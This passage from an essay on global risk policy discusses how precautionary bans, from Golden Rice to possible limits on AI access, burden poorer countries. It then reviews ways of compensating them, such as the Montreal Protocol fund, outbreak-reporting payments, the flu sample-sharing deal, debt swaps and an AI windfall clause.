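### What restrictions cost poorer countries

A precaution that does little harm in a rich country can do great harm in a poor one. For example, Taleb and his colleagues want the precautionary principle to apply to genetically modified crops everywhere. One such crop is Golden Rice, which contains beta-carotene that the body turns into vitamin A. By an old World Health Organization estimate, vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children each year, and about half of them die within a year. Europeans and Americans with varied diets would lose nothing from a ban on the rice.

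The Philippines approved Golden Rice for commercial growing in 2021. In April 2024 a Philippine appeals court revoked the permit on precautionary grounds, until the government could show that the rice was safe and that all legal requirements had been met. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that a ten-year delay of Golden Rice in India had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life. Their figure depends on how many people would have eaten the rice. Some of the delay may also have had causes other than opposition, since breeders struggled for years to produce varieties that yielded well. Vitamin capsules and a better diet can also prevent the vitamin A deficiency that the rice is meant to reduce.

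The case also shows that people within a poor country can have different interests. A network of Filipino farmers and scientists was among the groups that asked the court to stop the rice. Some farmers fear contamination of their own varieties or dependence on seed suppliers. A fair procedure would have to hear both these farmers and the parents of children at risk.

AI restrictions could create a similar conflict. If governments limited access to powerful models or computer chips, countries with few doctors and teachers might lose the most from delayed access, but they would be no better protected from a disaster than the countries where companies build the systems. Jones suggests that researchers studying risks from AI and pathogens should examine who bears such burdens, as climate change researchers already do.

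### Paying the people who bear the cost

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, included an arrangement of this kind. It gave developing countries that used little of the harmful chemicals ten extra years to phase them out. China and India still did not join, because the substitutes were expensive and rich countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990 governments agreed to create a fund, paid for by industrialised countries, to cover the extra cost of switching. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Later contributions to the fund came to more than $4 billion, a small sum compared with the cost of mitigating climate change.

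Countries also need compensation for sharing warnings. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19, and within days dozens of governments banned flights from southern Africa. A government that expects travel bans has a reason not to report the next outbreak. An automatic payment to countries that report dangerous outbreaks would weaken that reason, and would cost far less than finding out about an outbreak a month later.

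Indonesia used its bargaining power more directly in 2007, when it stopped sharing bird flu samples because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The dispute led to a World Health Organization agreement in 2011, under which companies that receive influenza samples promise benefits in return, such as a share of their vaccines. But governments may block exports in a pandemic, as several did with Covid-19 vaccines, and companies could then be unable to deliver what they promised. Vaccine factories in poorer countries would make the promise more credible.

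Debt relief is another way to pay. Jones reports that by 2018 developing countries were spending on average more than 10 per cent of government revenue on debt repayments, and some up to 70 per cent. She discusses swaps in which creditors cancel debt and the debtor government spends the savings on climate measures. Creditors could offer similar terms for monitoring new pathogens, though a government that has to spend on the creditors' priorities may have less for its own clinics.

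In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" for AI, under which developers would promise to give away part of their profits if these ever reached a substantial share of the world economy. The promise costs little while such profits are unlikely, and it would give people everywhere a stake in a technology that might endanger them. Courts would have to be able to enforce it against an extraordinarily rich company. It would also pay out only if things went well, so developers would still have to justify the risk of a disaster that left nobody able to collect.
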